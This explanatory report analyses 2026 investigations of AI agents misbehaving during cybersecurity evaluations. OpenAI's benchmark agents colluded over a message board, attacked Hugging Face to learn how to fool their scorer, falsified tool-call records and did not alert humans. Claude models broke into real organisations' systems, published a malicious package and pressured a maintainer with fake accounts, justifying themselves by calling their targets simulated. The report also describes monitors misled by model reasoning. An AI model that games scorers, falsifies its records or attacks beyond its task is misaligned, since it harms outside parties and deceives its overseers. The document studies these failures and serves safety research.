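Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning is the most direct evidence of motive in a log, but its value depends on whether it reflects what produced the action, a property called chain-of-thought faithfulness.

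Suppose someone adds a note to the refund agent's context saying that reviewers like generous refunds. If the agent then pays more but cites only the shop's policy in its reasoning, it has left out part of the cause. An investigator could not tell this from the log of a single run, because the log doesn't show what the agent would have paid without the note.

Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes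 in its reasoning.

The problem may be growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

An agent's written reasoning can be an excuse even when it leaves nothing out. If an agent writes that an attack is out of scope and then attacks anyway, the statement is fairly good evidence of what it knew, because it counts against what the agent did next. A statement that the target is only a simulation is harder to interpret, since it could be the reason for the attack or a justification for something the agent would have done anyway. OpenAI's agents often wrote that their attack was out of scope, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated.

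### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

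*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (pieces of text) long, and about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files from the agents' message board. They had to rely on these logs because they could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

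Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, the more obvious motive. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve through the specified vulnerability, and the agents soon found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But after reading the benchmark's published paper, they concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would help them fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer did not read transcripts, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

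AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tagged the reasons they found:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
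| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully and considered the two motives hard to separate. At least 86 of the 100 agents had both tags, so the ranking depends heavily on the analysts' judgement. The figure of 97 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents had all been using the same message board and may have copied their reasons from it.

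The agents' situation is better evidence of motive. Many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and they knew how to produce the flag, so stealing a solution or a flag would have gained them little. Information about the scorer might have helped. This argument still relies on the agents' written reasoning to show what they believed, but not on their accounts of why they attacked.

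Some agents also ran experiments that helped the group but were likely to ruin their own tasks. This suggests they cared about more than their own scores. However, several thought the scorer would reject their work anyway, so they had little to lose. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why they followed requests from the board.

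The evidence about what the agents knew is clearer. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended, and the investigators found no agent that considered hacking Hugging Face part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

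### Altered records and AI analysts

Every log-based method assumes that the log is accurate. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents deliberately falsified the record of some tool calls. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out. The agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always about fooling the automated scorer, and a separate search found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide their actions from people.

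Such alterations are worse for an investigator than random errors. An agent that is cheating has the most reason to change its record, so false entries are most likely in the runs under investigation and at the steps that matter most. Comparing the transcripts with a separate record can help, but collecting more transcripts does not solve the problem.

The message board gave the investigators a partial check on how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a little of that activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been resetting, so the investigators estimated that they had just over 90% of it. The board was not completely independent evidence, because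 the agents could write to it. Some tried to edit or delete messages, though the investigators saw no attempt succeed.

Three people could not read all this in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked the results but often had to trust them. They discovered some errors only after a while and expected there were more.

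The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. This is a bigger problem when inferring motives than when counting messages, because a sympathetic reader may accept an agent's excuse as its real reason. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done greater harm in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. They also did not cover the agents' use of message boards during training since May or their later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigation therefore gives a plausible account of these agents'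 aims that week, but it cannot show whether they would pursue the same aims elsewhere.

### Anthropic's explanation in July

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack prompted Anthropic to check its own logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a flag. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

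- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name. It attacked the company in four runs and took data from it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
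- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic largely accepted what the models had written. Mythos 5 and the research model had described their surroundings as simulated, so the company concluded that they believed this and attacked because of it. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure (the harness is the software that runs a test). It noted that the research model, its newest, had stopped by itself, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

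This explanation assumes that the models believed what they wrote and that the belief led them to attack. The second assumption is testable. If it is true, the models should be less likely to attack when the belief is weaker.

Anthropic ran such tests and withdrew its July explanation six weeks later. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness, which means pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

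### What Mythos 5 could recognise and what it ignored

Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet. It wrote that publishing the package would then be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it soon decided that it was in a simulation and never seriously revisited the question.

To find out whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results as such evidence for about 1% of its actions, treated them as part of the simulation for 72%, and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

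The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but the comparison may exaggerate its bias. The copies had to answer the question, while the original model was working on its task. The copies also hadn't read the instructions, which falsely said there was no internet access and so gave the original model some reason to expect a simulation.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The figure rose to about 40% after the software replaced the model's history with a summary for the second time.

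The answers also depended on who would read them. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic concludes that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. Alternatively, the model may have had no settled belief to report.

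In the most direct test of the July explanation, Anthropic edited tool results in the transcript to make the surroundings look more real or more simulated, then let the model continue. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, evidence of a real system raised the share of continuations in which it said the system was real, or hedged, from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, the same as without that evidence. If it had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, such a large increase in doubt should have changed how often it did so.

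A final edit showed that the belief did matter somewhat. When the model was told outright in a tool result that the server was on the public internet and not an imitation, it never tried to publish the package by the original route. In 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated place to publish it. The July explanation was therefore partly right, since Mythos 5 mostly avoided targets when it was certain they were real, but it was willing to continue when it only thought they might be.

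Habit seems to have contributed too. Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

The company also used two tools to examine the model's internal activations. The first, a natural language autoencoder, translates activations into a written description. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) at which the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the description indicated that the surroundings were real. The second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a particular word. In sentences that called the surroundings simulated, it found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

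These results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive. The first tool can produce false statements, and the second gives only scores for single words. A description of the model as "building a justification for continuing" may just be a summary of the text, which was an argument for continuing.

### Why the other two models attacked, and why one stopped

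The research model took more care than Mythos 5. After losing its target, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it was using a replica, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns of this period. In its reasoning, it classed 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while separate copies that judged each item alone classed 66% that way.

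In July, the most encouraging fact about this model was that it had stopped. To see how typical that was, Anthropic restarted it many times from just before that decision and let it take up to ten actions:

| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company appears to be fictional | 0% |
| The model's reasoning begins by saying that the target is simulated | 0% |
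| The model's reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| The model's reasoning begins by saying that the target is real | 100% |

The real company's name was therefore part of the reason the model stopped, but it usually wasn't enough to stop it. The original decision to stop looks largely like luck. A model that continued at first might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it tended to repeat its earlier decisions, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

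A different edit gives better evidence about motive. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In every continuation, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was offline. Like Ward and colleagues' test, this shows what the agent does when another option becomes available. Having no way to quit seems to have contributed to the attack. The model was not determined to attack someone, or even to find the flag by any means.

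The research model also admitted to bias, at least partly, whenever the investigators asked. This is weak evidence because the question, in the published example, was leading. It included the claim that the model was treating evidence for a simulation as decisive and explaining away the rest, and many models would agree when asked that way.

Opus 4.7 had a different reason for continuing. It knew that its target was a real company but thought it had permission. When asked, it said that the company was real in 89% of answers and that it was authorised to enter the system in 75%. Anthropic tested the importance of each belief by editing the transcript:

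| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Record showing that the company had existed for years | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The percentages fit 48 continuations per row, so the first two rows differ by only a few cases. The model changed its behaviour when given evidence that it lacked permission, but not when given more evidence that the company was real. This supports what the model had written about its reasons. But it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When the investigators asked who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that nobody had.

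### What access to the models changed

Without access to the models, Anthropic would have had little basis for treating the three incidents differently, because all three models had written something that made the attack sound acceptable. Reruns showed that permission did matter to Opus 4.7, that Mythos 5 carried on despite considerable doubt, and that the research model's decision to stop was unusual.

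No one has run such a test on the findings about OpenAI's agents. An investigator with access to the main model could restart agents just before they joined the attack and tell half of them that the scorer did not read transcripts. If fooling the scorer was their main motive, far fewer agents in that half should attack Hugging Face than in the other half. If just as many did, the investigator would have to look for another motive, such as following the group.

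Both investigations also found that an agent's reasoning can persuade an AI reader. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the actions and tool results. Reading the reasoning made this monitor much worse at spotting the attack. An investigator who uses AI analysts could run them with and without the reasoning and examine the cases where the results differ.

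Reruns also have weaknesses. Anthropic restarted the models in the middle of transcripts that often already contained harmful actions, and a Claude model invented the tool results that followed. Language models graded most of the continuations. The company trusts comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts more than any single rate, because a grader's mistakes are less likely to affect a comparison. But it says it generally trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since the explanation it had to withdraw was based on written reasoning.

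### Training causes and simulated replicas

Explaining why a model attacked does not explain how it came to behave that way. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Mild forms appeared in 1.7% to 4.1% of training episodes across five models, but did not become more common as training progressed. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated, which was true during training.

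Anthropic probably made matters worse when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, one of which practised tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not succeed. The company released the other, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a half-trained copy of the model and added more tasks that taught appropriate limits. The resulting model scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released one. This shows that such training helps, but it doesn't establish what caused the problem.

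To see whether the behaviour would recur, Anthropic built simulated exercises with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so the results may not predict how it would treat real people. The program that ran the exercises also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

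Another simulation imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight released models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38% of runs. Similar training might help explain what OpenAI's agents did, but a simplified test of another company's model cannot establish that.

AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

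Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied the incident for AISI using simulated replicas, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that doubt did not stop the model. The researchers saw similar behaviour in models from other companies. They recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model has written that it is in a simulation.

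Access to the models did not settle why newer ones behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models are better trained or know when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would also do well in simulated replicas, so good results there do not show which explanation is right.

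In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment of Anthropic's August risk report. METR based that assessment on the report alone, without the wider access promised for the incident investigation.
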